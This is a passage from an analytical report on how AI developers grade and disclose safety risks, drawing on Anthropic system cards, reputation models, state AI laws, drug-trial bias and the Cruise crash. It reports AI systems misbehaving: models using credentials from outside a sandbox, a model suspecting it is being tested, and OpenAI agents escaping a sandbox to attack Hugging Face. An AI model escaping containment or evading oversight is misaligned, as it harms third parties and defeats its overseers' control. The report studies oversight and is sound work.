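In the numerical example so far, a system is safe or unsafe, a test result is favourable or adverse, and the developer reports one or the other. In practice, companies grade some risks in words, judge others against thresholds, such as OpenAI's "critical" level, and attach conditions to both. Some of the earlier results might therefore hold only because the example is simplified.

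### The state, the evidence and the report

A system's risk can take any value, so the state is binary only once someone has set a threshold. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets two for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known type of weapon. It crosses the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new type.

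Anthropic reports on both thresholds in its system cards, the documents on abilities, safeguards and risks that it publishes with each release. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats that model as having crossed CB-1 but not CB-2. The conclusion about CB-1 is a precaution rather than a finding. Anthropic finds it hard to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1, so it assumes that it does and applies the matching safeguards. Once those are in place, it considers the exact answer less important.

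The evidence behind safety conclusions is much more fine-grained than a yes or no. In one exercise, teams used Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, on research tasks. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, and the equivalent figure for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. However, no team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes these results and agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of the CB-2 threshold, but asks what higher number would have met it.

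A yes-or-no safety conclusion doesn't show how close the evidence was to the threshold, which matters most when it was close. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of the company's research, and it stated that Mythos 5.2 did not do so. thezvi objected, citing an estimate that AI was speeding up research at the company by a factor of 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When the statisticians behind the estimate refitted their model 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or more. The estimate concerned a newer internal AI model, though thezvi considers it reasonably close to Mythos 5.2 in ability.

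The day after the release, Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold after all. The two statements don't strictly conflict, because the threshold also covers acceleration the company expects, and Anthropic based the later statement on future models. But a reader who saw only "no" and then "yes" might think the evidence had changed overnight.

### What the grades convey

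Anthropic rates misalignment risk on a verbal scale. It rated the risk from Opus 5 "very low" in July 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026) changed the rating to "low" in August. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 repeated the new rating on 1 September, as did its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 three weeks later. Mythos 5.2 received the same rating, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The summaries of the July and September cards give no probability for either rating.

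A yes-or-no report would have missed the change in August, because Anthropic released models both before and after it and would have reported "safe enough" throughout. The company attributed the new grade to greater uncertainty, following disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. People who had read those disclosures could have revised their own estimates without waiting for Anthropic, so they would have learned more from the new grade if it had come before the disclosures.

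Risk can also rise without a change in grade. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the risk as very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi quotes a similar qualification for that model. In both cases, the change appeared in the comparison with earlier models rather than in the grade.

The grade also does not follow any single test. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and most of the tasks were impossible without escaping it. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Yet Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos 5.2 "low", a worse grade than the "very low" it had given Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards.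 This may be reasonable, since a grade sums up many kinds of evidence. For example, Mythos 5.2's output expressed suspicion of a test more often than that of other recent Claude models, which makes its good results less reassuring. But an outsider cannot tell from the grade how Anthropic weighed the evidence.

The August Risk Report is closer to a safety case than the system cards are, because Anthropic grades the steps of its argument as well as the conclusion. For example, Anthropic claims that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely", but grades each of the four supporting sub-claims only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

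Weak pieces of evidence can together justify a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose that such misalignment initially had a probability of 50%, and that any one of the four pieces alone would reduce it to 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. Four independent pieces would reduce the odds to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1%. If all four reflected the same evidence, the probability would stay at 25%. A reader who wants to rely on "very unlikely" therefore has to examine how much the pieces overlap.

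### Safe for whom, and with what safeguards

A conclusion also has a scope. In February, Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". That assessment covered only harm caused largely by the model's own actions and left out cases in which people intentionally use the model to do harm.

A safety conclusion also applies as of a particular date. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all its models at the time of publication, and each later system card describes what a new model changes. thezvi likes this arrangement but worries that Anthropic will dismiss each change as minor and keep repeating an argument that no longer holds.

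A developer can make different release decisions about the same model depending on its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Calling the underlying model "safe" or "unsafe" would not be enough to support both decisions.

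### Where the developer draws the line

If a regulator must either approve or refuse, it only needs to know whether the evidence meets its threshold. A binary report can convey this, provided the developer uses the same threshold.

Suppose that tests can have three results. A strong result puts the probability of safety at 0.95, a middling one at 0.70 and a poor one at 0.20, and they occur with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The overall probability of safety is still 0.70. If developers report both strong and middling results as "safe", then

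P(safe | "safe") = (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.70) / 0.8 = 0.66 / 0.80 = 0.825

This is above the regulator's threshold of 0.80, so the regulator approves the middling systems, which it would have refused if it had seen the evidence. The results for 1,000 systems are below, with an unsafe approval again counting four times as much as a mistaken refusal.

| What developers report | Systems approved | Unsafe systems approved | Safe systems refused | Regulator's loss |
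|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 700 | 700 |
| "Safe" for strong and middling results | 800 | 140 | 40 | 600 |
| "Safe" for strong results only | 400 | 20 | 320 | 400 |
| All three grades | 400 | 20 | 320 | 400 |

The misplaced line raises the regulator's loss by 200, although the report is still better than no report. With the line in the right place, two grades serve the regulator as well as three.

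Developers can use the wrong threshold for calling a system safe without being dishonest. A developer that only wants to be right will report that a system is safe if it thinks the probability of safety is above 0.50, while the regulator's threshold is 0.80. The regulator could instead ask whether the probability is at least 0.80, but developers that want approval would still be tempted to say yes even when it is lower.

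A third grade becomes useful once the regulator has a third option. Suppose the regulator can allow a restricted release, with a loss of 1 if the system is unsafe and 0.3 if it is safe, on a scale where refusing a safe system is a loss of 1. With three grades reported honestly, it would approve the strong systems, restrict the middling ones and refuse the rest, for a loss of 324. With a two-grade report, its lowest possible loss is 378. A yes-or-no model is therefore a poor fit for releases like those of Fable and Mythos.

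### Why reputation may leave only two grades

A regulator that asks developers for finer grades than "safe" or "unsafe" may not get honest ones. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) studied experts who want to appear well informed and whose evidence can vary continuously in strength. They proved that in equilibrium such an expert conveys at most two distinct messages, however many are available. The expert can show which conclusion the evidence supports, but not how strongly.

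Valsecchi sets out the assumptions behind this result. The main one, beyond those of the basic reputational model, is that each observation is either informative or pure noise, and that more able experts are more likely to get informative ones. Ottaviani and Sørensen analyze a more general case and conclude only that experts can credibly communicate part of what they know, so the limit of two messages may not always hold.

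The numerical example shows how a middle grade can give developers a reason to misreport. If a third of the original tests are inconclusive, equally often for competent and weaker developers, an honest "inconclusive" gives no information about competence and leaves the developer's reputation at 0.50. An honest adverse report would give it an expected reputation of only 0.425, so a developer with an adverse result would do better to call it inconclusive. Without that grade, the same developer would report the result honestly, because a false favourable report would leave it with an expected reputation of 0.375.

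Developers would be less tempted to report an inconclusive result if the regulator knew that weaker developers got more of them, because the report would then count against them. It also helps if developers provide supporting evidence. On a test of running covert influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 trained without the usual safeguards scored within a range that Anthropic associates with greater danger. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive, explaining that the test appeared too easy for current models and used simulated rather than human targets. These reasons are sensible, and outsiders can assess them, which they couldn't do if Anthropic had reported only that the result was inconclusive.

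Treating reports as binary is a convenient simplification, but Ottaviani and Sørensen's result means that reputational concern may also make them binary. The result does not show that Anthropic's grades amount to only two messages, because the company has other motives and publishes evidence alongside its conclusions.

### When experts leave out the conditions

Concern for reputation can also lead experts to leave conditions out of their advice. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (Davies, 2022) models an expert who wants the listener to choose well but also wants to seem competent. The expert can recommend an action outright or only if some condition holds. The condition is useful only if the expert is competent, and neither the expert nor the listener knows whether this is the case. Unconditional advice is right half the time whether or not the expert is competent, so the listener learns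 nothing about the expert from the outcome. Conditional advice is right more often on average, but the listener can learn about the expert's competence from whether it turns out to be right.

That test doesn't change the expert's reputation on average. An expert who gives equal weight to gains and losses in reputation will therefore include the condition, while one who gives more weight to losses may leave it out. In one of Davies's examples, the expert has a 25% chance of being competent, and including the condition raises the chance of a correct choice from 50% to 60%. A correct choice would raise the probability of competence to 37.5%, and a mistake would lower it to about 6%. If the value of a reputation is proportional to the square root of this probability, the expert includes the condition only if a perfect reputation is worth less than 3.07 times as much as a correct choice.

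The expert becomes even more cautious if keeping the job requires a reputation at least as good as the current one. With the same figures, the expert would then include the condition only if the job were worth at most a quarter as much as a correct choice. A regulator that dropped any developer whose reputation slipped might therefore receive vaguer reports.

In a safety case, the equivalent would be to write "safe" instead of "safe if the filters block nearly all requests for help with weapons". Davies's argument applies only partly, because a developer that called a system safe without conditions would still lose reputation if the system failed, and because a specialist regulator could ask about conditions, whereas Davies's listener does not know which ones might matter. The many conditions in Anthropic's system cards suggest that the pressure to simplify does not always lead developers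 to leave conditions out.

### Which results survive finer reports

Several of the earlier results do not depend on there being only two possible reports. A developer that cares only about approval conveys no information, however many grades it can choose from. Crawford and Sobel's result assumes a continuous scale, and unravelling works even for evidence as fine-grained as Grossman's apple counts. An optimistic developer would still mislead the regulator, though perhaps by only one grade.

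The specific numbers are less robust, because the range of priors that allows honest reporting (0.25 to 0.75) and the twentyfold weight on reputation both depend on tests having two equally reliable results. With finer evidence, reports are almost never completely honest in Ottaviani and Sørensen's models, but developers can shade their reports slightly instead of reversing them, and a regulator can adjust for that, as in Kartik's model.

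Data on how graded models behave could show whether real grades carry information, but serious incidents are too rare to provide an answer soon. If 5% of models graded "low" and 1% of those graded "very low" caused such an incident, a study would need nearly 300 models in each grade to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. More common events, such as attempts to get around safeguards, could provide an answer sooner. Anthropic already reports that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 made such attempts in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, and it could publish in advance the rates it expects for each grade.

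It could also state in advance which test results would change a grade. thezvi asks what results would have changed Anthropic's mind, about cyber-attacks as well as biology. Outside evaluators could then grade the same evidence without seeing the company's grade. If they often disagreed with one another, the grades would have no settled meaning. If they agreed with one another but regularly chose a worse grade than the company, the regulator would know roughly how far to discount the company's reports.

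## Are verdicts and outcomes public?

A grade such as "low" can earn a developer a reputation for accuracy only if people later find out whether the risk was low. Most of the calculations so far have assumed that people find out.

A report is public if outsiders can read the developer's conclusion, as they can in Anthropic's system cards. A verdict is public if they can see what a regulator decided about that conclusion, and an outcome is public if they can see whether the system proved safe. Policy debate is often about verdicts. The British parliamentary committee, for instance, wants a regulator that could delay or prohibit a release. But models of reputation usually depend on outcomes being public, and a regulator could announce all its decisions without anyone learning which reports were right.

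### What the laws require

In July 2026, Illinois became the third American state, after California and New York, to require large AI developers to report on safety (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). In all three states, the main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations.

The European Union's AI Act covers models trained with a tenth of that computing power, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. A Code of Practice describes how companies can comply. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that have signed the code's safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it must show that it complies in another way.

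The table compares the rules as enacted and gives their status in December 2026. The state entries follow the statutes as given in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
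| Status | Signatories expected to comply since August 2025; enforcement due from August 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Signed in July 2026; framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 |
| What the developer reports | Safety framework, risk report on each model, serious incidents | Safety framework, summary of each new model's risk assessments, summaries of risks from internal use, critical incidents | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit |
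| To whom | European AI Office | The public; for internal use and incidents, the Office of Emergency Services | The public; for internal use and incidents, an office in the Department of Financial Services | The public; for internal use, the state emergency agency; for incidents and audits, also the attorney general |
| What is published | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Framework and model summaries, with redactions; anonymised incident figures from 2027 | As in California; incident figures from 2028 | As in California, plus redacted audit reports; incident figures from 2029 |
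| Official verdict before release | None | None | None | None |
| Maximum penalty for false statements | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The states' timing rules do not provide time for a verdict before a model's release. A developer must publish its summary before or at release, so the public may first read the safety conclusion on release day. A system card that contains the required information satisfies this requirement.

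Under the European Code, developers themselves decide whether a model's risks are acceptable and whether to go ahead, according to a comparison of company policies by the Future of Life Institute (2025). The AI Act lets the Commission demand changes to a model or its withdrawal after release, which would amount to a verdict.

Illinois comes closest to an independent judgement. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor each year who has no financial interest in the company and whose fee does not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and with its own safety framework. The developer has 30 days to publish a redacted version of the report. But the auditor judges compliance rather than safety, so a developer with a lenient framework could pass while releasing a dangerous model. The law firm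 Akerman compares the Illinois law to American securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves buyers to judge it.

Verdicts are also missing well beyond the places these laws cover. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions where no frontier developer is based. None of those 19 legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Almost all the public bodies that do evaluate models lack the power to act on what they find.

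The state penalties for false statements are small. A company has to earn more than $500 million a year to count as a large developer, so a first fine cannot exceed 0.2% of its annual revenue. The state laws also forbid smaller frontier developers from misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clauses apply only to large developers. All three states exempt statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. An optimistic developer therefore has a defence only if its optimism was reasonable as well as sincere.

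California's law was stricter in earlier drafts. A committee version, described in the California State Assembly's *SB 53*, included yearly outside audits from 2030, which the final law omits. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, later amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exemption, and made risk assessments of internally used models confidential. They also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The confidentiality and the narrower incident reporting matter most for reputation, because they reduce what outsiders can learn about whether a developer's conclusions were right.

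### How often the truth has to come out

The numerical example again assumes a prior of 0.70, a developer that gains nothing from approval and a regulator that expects honest reports. If the outcome stays hidden, the regulator can judge the developer only by its report. Competent developers obtain favourable signals on 66% of systems and weaker developers on 54%, because most systems are safe and competent developers recognise safe systems more often. A favourable report therefore raises the developer's reputation from 0.50 to 0.55, and an adverse one lowers it to 0.425.

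Let v be the probability that the outcome comes to light. A developer with an adverse signal can expect the following reputation:

Honest adverse report: 0.425

False favourable report: v × 0.375 + (1 − v) × 0.55

The honest report is worth 0.425 on average whether or not the outcome emerges. The false report becomes less attractive as v rises, and the two are equal when

v = (0.55 − 0.425) / (0.55 − 0.375) = 0.125 / 0.175 = 0.71.

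Honesty therefore pays only if the truth comes out at least 71% of the time.

This calculation treats good and bad outcomes as equally visible, whereas people usually notice an AI system's safety only when it fails. Suppose instead that outsiders never receive proof that a system is safe and see only harm from unsafe ones. If h is the share of unsafe systems whose danger becomes visible, a favourable report followed by no visible harm gives the developer a reputation of

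(0.66 − 0.03h) / (1.20 − 0.15h).

The developer's reputation falls to 0.20 if harm appears, which happens with probability 0.5625h after an adverse signal. An honest adverse report then gives a higher expected reputation (0.425) than a false favourable one only if h is at least about 0.74. The table gives the expected reputation from a false favourable report in both cases.

| Chance of exposure | Any outcome can come to light | Only harm can come to light |
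|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 80% | 0.410 | 0.414 |
| 50% | 0.463 | 0.468 |
| 20% | 0.515 | 0.519 |
| 0% | 0.550 | 0.550 |

A commercial gain from approval makes these conditions stricter. If 80% of outcomes are visible, the reputational advantage of honesty shrinks from 0.05 to 0.015, so a developer reports honestly only if it values its reputation at least about 67 times as much as approval, instead of 20 times. If fewer than 71% are visible, no multiple is high enough, because caring more about its reputation gives the developer more reason to lie.

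Better tests make hidden outcomes much less damaging. If competent developers judged correctly 99% of the time and weaker ones 80%, honest reporting would be in a developer's interest as long as at least 23% of outcomes became public. An adverse signal would then be much stronger evidence of danger, so a developer that ignored it would run a greater risk of being proved wrong when the outcome became public.

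### Can a public verdict replace the outcome?

The public learns nothing new about a developer's competence from a verdict that follows mechanically from the developer's report. If the regulator approves every system with a favourable report, for example, anyone who has read the report already knows the verdict.

A regulator can do more by testing the system itself. Suppose that its test is right 75% of the time, that its errors are independent of the developer's, and that it publishes the result, but that the real outcome never becomes known. After an adverse signal, a false favourable report would still give the developer an expected reputation of 0.53, compared with 0.425 for an honest one. The regulator's test would have to be right about 96% of the time before an honest report gave the developer the higher expected reputation.

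A published disagreement does little harm to the developer when the regulator may be mistaken. If the regulator's test contradicts a favourable report, the developer's reputation falls only to 0.48, compared with 0.20 when events prove the report wrong. The regulator could also refuse approval based on its own test, but that protects the public directly rather than through the developer's concern for its reputation.

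### Refused systems and rare disasters

No one observes the outcome of a refused system, so no one will identify the 175 safe systems among the 400 with adverse reports in the original example. The regulator would see only the 75 failures among 600 approved systems, a failure rate of 12.5%. A more cautious testing method might approve only 400 systems, 350 of them safe and 50 unsafe. Its failure rate would also be 12.5%, although it would reject twice as many safe systems. A regulator that looked only at failure rates might consider the two methods equally accurate. It could notice that one approved fewer systems, but without outcomes for the rejected ones, it could not tell whether that method was too cautious or the systems were more dangerous.

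When a regulator refuses a system, the developer also loses the chance to show that its warning was right. In the example this makes no difference to its reputation on average, but it matters to a developer with more evidence than its report conveys. Suppose a separate team, also right 75% of the time, obtains a second adverse signal that the regulator does not know about. The developer now puts the probability of danger at 0.79. An adverse report would give it an expected reputation of 0.52 if the outcome were going to become known, but its reputation stays at 0.425 if refusal hides the outcome. A regulator could recover some of this information by continuing to test refused systems in isolation, or by allowing a restricted release where the possible harm was limited.

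For the most serious risks, even using an approved system may not reveal whether it is safe. Suppose that an unsafe system has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year. It would have to stay in use for about 134 years before the chance that a disaster had exposed it reached 74%. AI companies replace their models far sooner. Over two years, the chance would be about 2%, and a developer that hid an adverse signal could expect a reputation of 0.55.

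A system with a one-in-a-thousand annual risk of such a disaster would be at 10,000 times the one-in-ten-million limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, yet it would still have a 99% chance of going ten years without a disaster. Its developer would then have a decade of apparent success to show, like the Nimrod's thirty years of flying.

Regulators can partly make up for this by learning from less serious events, such as a model escaping its restrictions without hurting anyone. These events are more common than disasters and can show that a claim in a safety case was false, but existing rules make little use of them. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the Californian and European incident rules that found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that are individually too minor to report. They also note that Britain's AISI recorded 19 cases of unsanctioned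 action by AI agents across ten evaluation runs. AISI published these voluntarily, so such evidence can become public before a catastrophe happens.

### How two incidents surfaced

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that an outcome can become public before the company responsible announces it. Hugging Face, whose platform hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack came from its own agents, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). OpenAI had been testing how well two models could carry out cyber-attacks and had turned off the filters that normally block such activity. It had confined the agents to a sandbox without internet access, but they exploited a previously unknown software flaw, got online and attacked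 Hugging Face.

The public learned of the breach because the victim was an organisation outside OpenAI that was able to detect it and willing to report it. If the agents had escaped without breaking into another organisation, outsiders would probably have known only if OpenAI told them. The attack was strong evidence that OpenAI's containment had failed, but much weaker evidence about whether the released versions of its models were safe, because those had filters and different permissions.

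OpenAI may have had no duty under the state laws to report the attack. Arnold and Llerena examined the definition of a "critical safety incident", which is the same in California, New York and Illinois. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

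The agents had got around OpenAI's restrictions, but it was unclear in July whether they had tried to conceal doing so. The test was meant to measure their hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the attack probably did not fall under the exception for tests. The last condition was the hardest to meet, because the attack caused limited financial damage and no injuries. Arnold and Llerena concluded that the laws arguably did not apply. They object that the law makes deception or a greater risk a condition for reporting an incident, when officials often need a report to find out whether either was involved.

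The European Code is broader in that it has a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches, according to Kodama and Chen. Signatories must report these breaches to the AI Office within five days, and later add a root cause analysis and a description of the chain of events. The states require only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use.

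Even a mandatory report might have little effect on a developer's public reputation. All three states exempt incident reports from public records requests, and the yearly summaries their agencies publish must be anonymous and aggregated. A reader could learn how many incidents occurred, but not which developer had been wrong about which model. Officials who receive the original reports could see this, so the reputational incentive depends on how much developers care about the opinion of a state office that has no power to block a release.

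However, Arnold and Llerena point out that when reporting is voluntary, companies that provide information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. They suggest that laws could let companies submit anonymous, aggregated reports, so that governments learn about problems without punishing whoever discovers them. This would probably produce more reports, but it would remove much of the reputational pressure to be accurate. A possible compromise is to keep reports of minor incidents anonymous and name the developer when an incident contradicts a specific claim in a published safety report.

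The second incident involved access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August 2026 and reported it to the Australian government in September. In between, anyone who relied on OpenAI to disclose the incident would have judged the company without knowing about it. The regular incident reports under the four sets of rules go to an American state office or the European AI Office, so they would not by themselves have informed the Australian government.

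In both cases the truth came out within weeks, faster than the models of reputation require. But the two cases can't show what share of incidents becomes public, because hidden incidents can't be counted. Both also involved intrusions into computer systems, which leave records investigators can trace. An AI model that gave someone slightly better advice on making a weapon might leave no comparable evidence.

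### When transparency makes advice worse

If hidden outcomes weaken the case for honesty, publishing more information may help. The economist Andrea Prat argued in a 2005 paper, *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, that its effect depends on what people get to see. He modelled an expert who acts for someone else, has private information, and wants to appear able. In his model, the other party benefits from seeing the consequences of the expert's action, but seeing the action itself can do harm, because the expert may ignore useful information and do whatever people expect an able expert to do. When that happens, decisions get worse and it becomes harder to tell which experts are able.

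Prat's problem arises when one kind of private information is much more typical of able experts than another kind is. In the numerical example, favourable signals are more typical of competent developers. If the public sees reports but rarely sees outcomes, developers therefore have a reason to call every system safe.

Secrecy can remove that reason. Suppose half of all outcomes become public, and nobody whose opinion matters to the developer sees its report until then. If the outcome never becomes public, the developer's reputation stays at 0.50, whatever it reported. The table shows what a developer with an adverse signal can expect.

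| When people see the report | Honest adverse report | False favourable report |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.425 | 0.463 |
| Only once the outcome is known | 0.463 | 0.438 |

Delaying publication makes honesty the better choice for the developer, even though outcomes are no more visible than before. If the developer gained nothing from approval, honesty would then be the better choice at any level of visibility above zero.

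It would be hard to keep the verdict secret for a model on public sale, because the release itself shows that the developer considered the model acceptable and that no regulator stopped it. Keeping the approval secret would conceal very little and make the regulator's mistakes harder to find. Publishing the verdict and its reasons lets outsiders check whether the regulator applied its standard consistently, other developers learn what evidence it accepted, and researchers compare its decisions with later events. These are strong reasons to publish verdicts on releases.

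Publishing verdicts could still make a regulator more conformist. If people see its decisions immediately but rarely find out whether they were right, it may approve what other experts expect it to approve. Or it may reject too many systems, because people can blame it for a disaster but will seldom see the benefits of a system it kept off the market. Publishing the evidence and reasoning would help, since readers could then judge the quality of a decision without waiting for the outcome. The same consideration applies to whether companies should publish their internal evaluators' assessments.

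Prat's argument is stronger before a decision is final. An employee who writes the dissenting report in OpenAI's training reviews, for example, might be less candid if colleagues and customers could read it the next day. A company could show such advice to the reviewers at once and publish it after the model had been in use for some time. The delay would have to be set in advance, or the company could withhold embarrassing advice indefinitely.

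The states' confidential reports on internal use come closest to this arrangement. Developers send these reports in summary form every three months, or on another agreed schedule, and the public cannot request them. Confidentiality may make the reports franker, but a developer that cares what the receiving office thinks of it still has a reason to sound confident. The office would have to compare each report with later incidents to find out whether that confidence was justified, and none of the three laws requires this.

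## Is the favourable lean deliberate?

A regulator that compared every safety report with later events could find out how often favourable reports were wrong, but not whether the developers knew of the errors when they wrote the reports.

### Two motives, one report

In the numerical example, two developers both get an adverse signal from their tests. The strategic developer correctly puts the probability that its system is safe at 0.44, but reports "safe" because it wants approval. The optimistic developer started with a probability of 0.80 instead of 0.70, so it arrives at 0.57 and reports "safe" because it believes the system is safe. The regulator receives the same report from both, and the two systems are equally likely to be unsafe.

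A long record of developers' reports and their accuracy would not show whether the lean is deliberate. If one group of developers knowingly turns 40% of its adverse signals into favourable reports and another sincerely misreads 40% as favourable, both groups send the same number of favourable reports and are wrong equally often. Statisticians call this an identification problem because both explanations predict the same data.

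Whether the lean is deliberate hardly matters for a single approval, because the regulator should discount strategic and optimistic developers' reports equally. It matters when the regulator wants to change how developers report. Suppose reputation plays no role and the regulator fines a developer whenever an approved system proves unsafe. After an adverse signal, the strategic developer puts the probability of being fined at 0.56, so a fine of 1.8 times the value of approval is enough to make it report honestly. The optimist who initially put the probability that the system was safe at 0.80 now puts the probability of being fined at 0.43, and keeps reporting "safe" until the fine reaches 2.3 times the value of approval.

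A developer that has misread an adverse signal as favourable thinks it has only a 12.5% chance of paying the fine, so the fine would have to be eight times the value of approval to stop it from seeking approval. A developer with a truly favourable signal expects the same chance of paying, so any fine that stopped the first developer would also stop the second.

Fining developers for lying, rather than for being wrong, would spare honest developers, but it would not affect sincere optimists. Larger rewards for accuracy might not help either, since the debaters in the earlier experiment kept their bias when the reward rose tenfold. To counter optimism, a regulator has to change how developers gather and interpret evidence.

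In principle, these different responses offer a test. If a higher penalty for lying made favourable reports much rarer, some of the earlier ones had probably been skewed on purpose. But new penalties tend to arrive with new reporting duties and public attention, which might also make an optimistic developer look harder at its results.

### Company-funded drug trials

To measure a favourable lean, researchers need disinterested findings on the same question for comparison. Medicine has them, because companies, governments and universities all fund trials. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

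| Outcome | Sponsored studies relative to others (risk ratio) | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of the sponsored studies had favourable efficacy results if half of the other studies did. The evidence on harms is too limited to show whether the two groups differ.

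The last row is the most relevant to safety cases because it compares what a study found with what its authors concluded. Conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies, and a company cannot produce that gap just by testing better drugs. The gap could arise because authors knowingly overstated weak results or because they sincerely believed in the product.

Sponsored studies did no worse than other studies on most standard checks for bias and did better on blinding, which keeps participants or researchers from knowing who receives which treatment. Lundh and colleagues infer that the standard checks miss some bias. A regulator that checked only whether a developer ran its evaluations properly might likewise miss a favourable lean.

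The review rates the evidence on efficacy results as only moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Its search ended in 2015, although *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, still cites the figure of 1.34. The review also could not combine the papers' estimates of how large the drugs' effects were. *Financial conflicts of interest and estimated intervention effects* adds that some of the papers probably compared trials of different drugs for different diseases, so companies might have better results partly because they test more promising drugs.

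Oostrom (2024) avoided this problem in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* by comparing trials that tested the same antidepressants or antipsychotics against the same alternatives but had different funders. For example, the antidepressant Effexor outperformed Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded by Effexor's manufacturer, Wyeth, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer or marketer was involved in the trial.

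Most of this gap arose because trials that favoured the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published. The gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials, while differences in dose, trial length and patients explained little of it. The companies had unfavourable results that they did not publish, so misread data cannot be the main cause. But a company that believes in its drug may sincerely regard a disappointing trial as botched and not worth publishing.

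The gap was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance. Other rules and attitudes changed in the same period, so registration may not explain the whole reduction. Registration exposes missing results whether a company left them out cynically or in good faith, so a regulator can use it against selective testing without first establishing the company's motive.

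### What Cruise knew

Investigators came closer to answering that question at Cruise, a self-driving car company majority-owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran her over and stopped. It then failed to detect her underneath, tried to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet.

An investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, found that more than 100 employees had been told of the dragging before Cruise briefed officials the next day. Staff planned to show a video and let it "speak for itself". In the briefing for the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the part of the video that showed the dragging did not play, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

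That afternoon Cruise filed a written report. NHTSA asked on its form for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but Cruise left the dragging out of the report and out of an update about a week later. Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video on the day of the first report, and NHTSA discovered the omission by watching it. Cruise first described the dragging in a written crash report on 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2024). By then California had suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless cars.

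Quinn Emanuel concluded in January 2024 that the evidence so far did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. According to Cruise, which published the findings, the law firm blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude towards officials, and a fixation on correcting news reports that the Cruise car had caused the accident. In September, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA, which asserted that the company knew about the dragging when it filed both reports.

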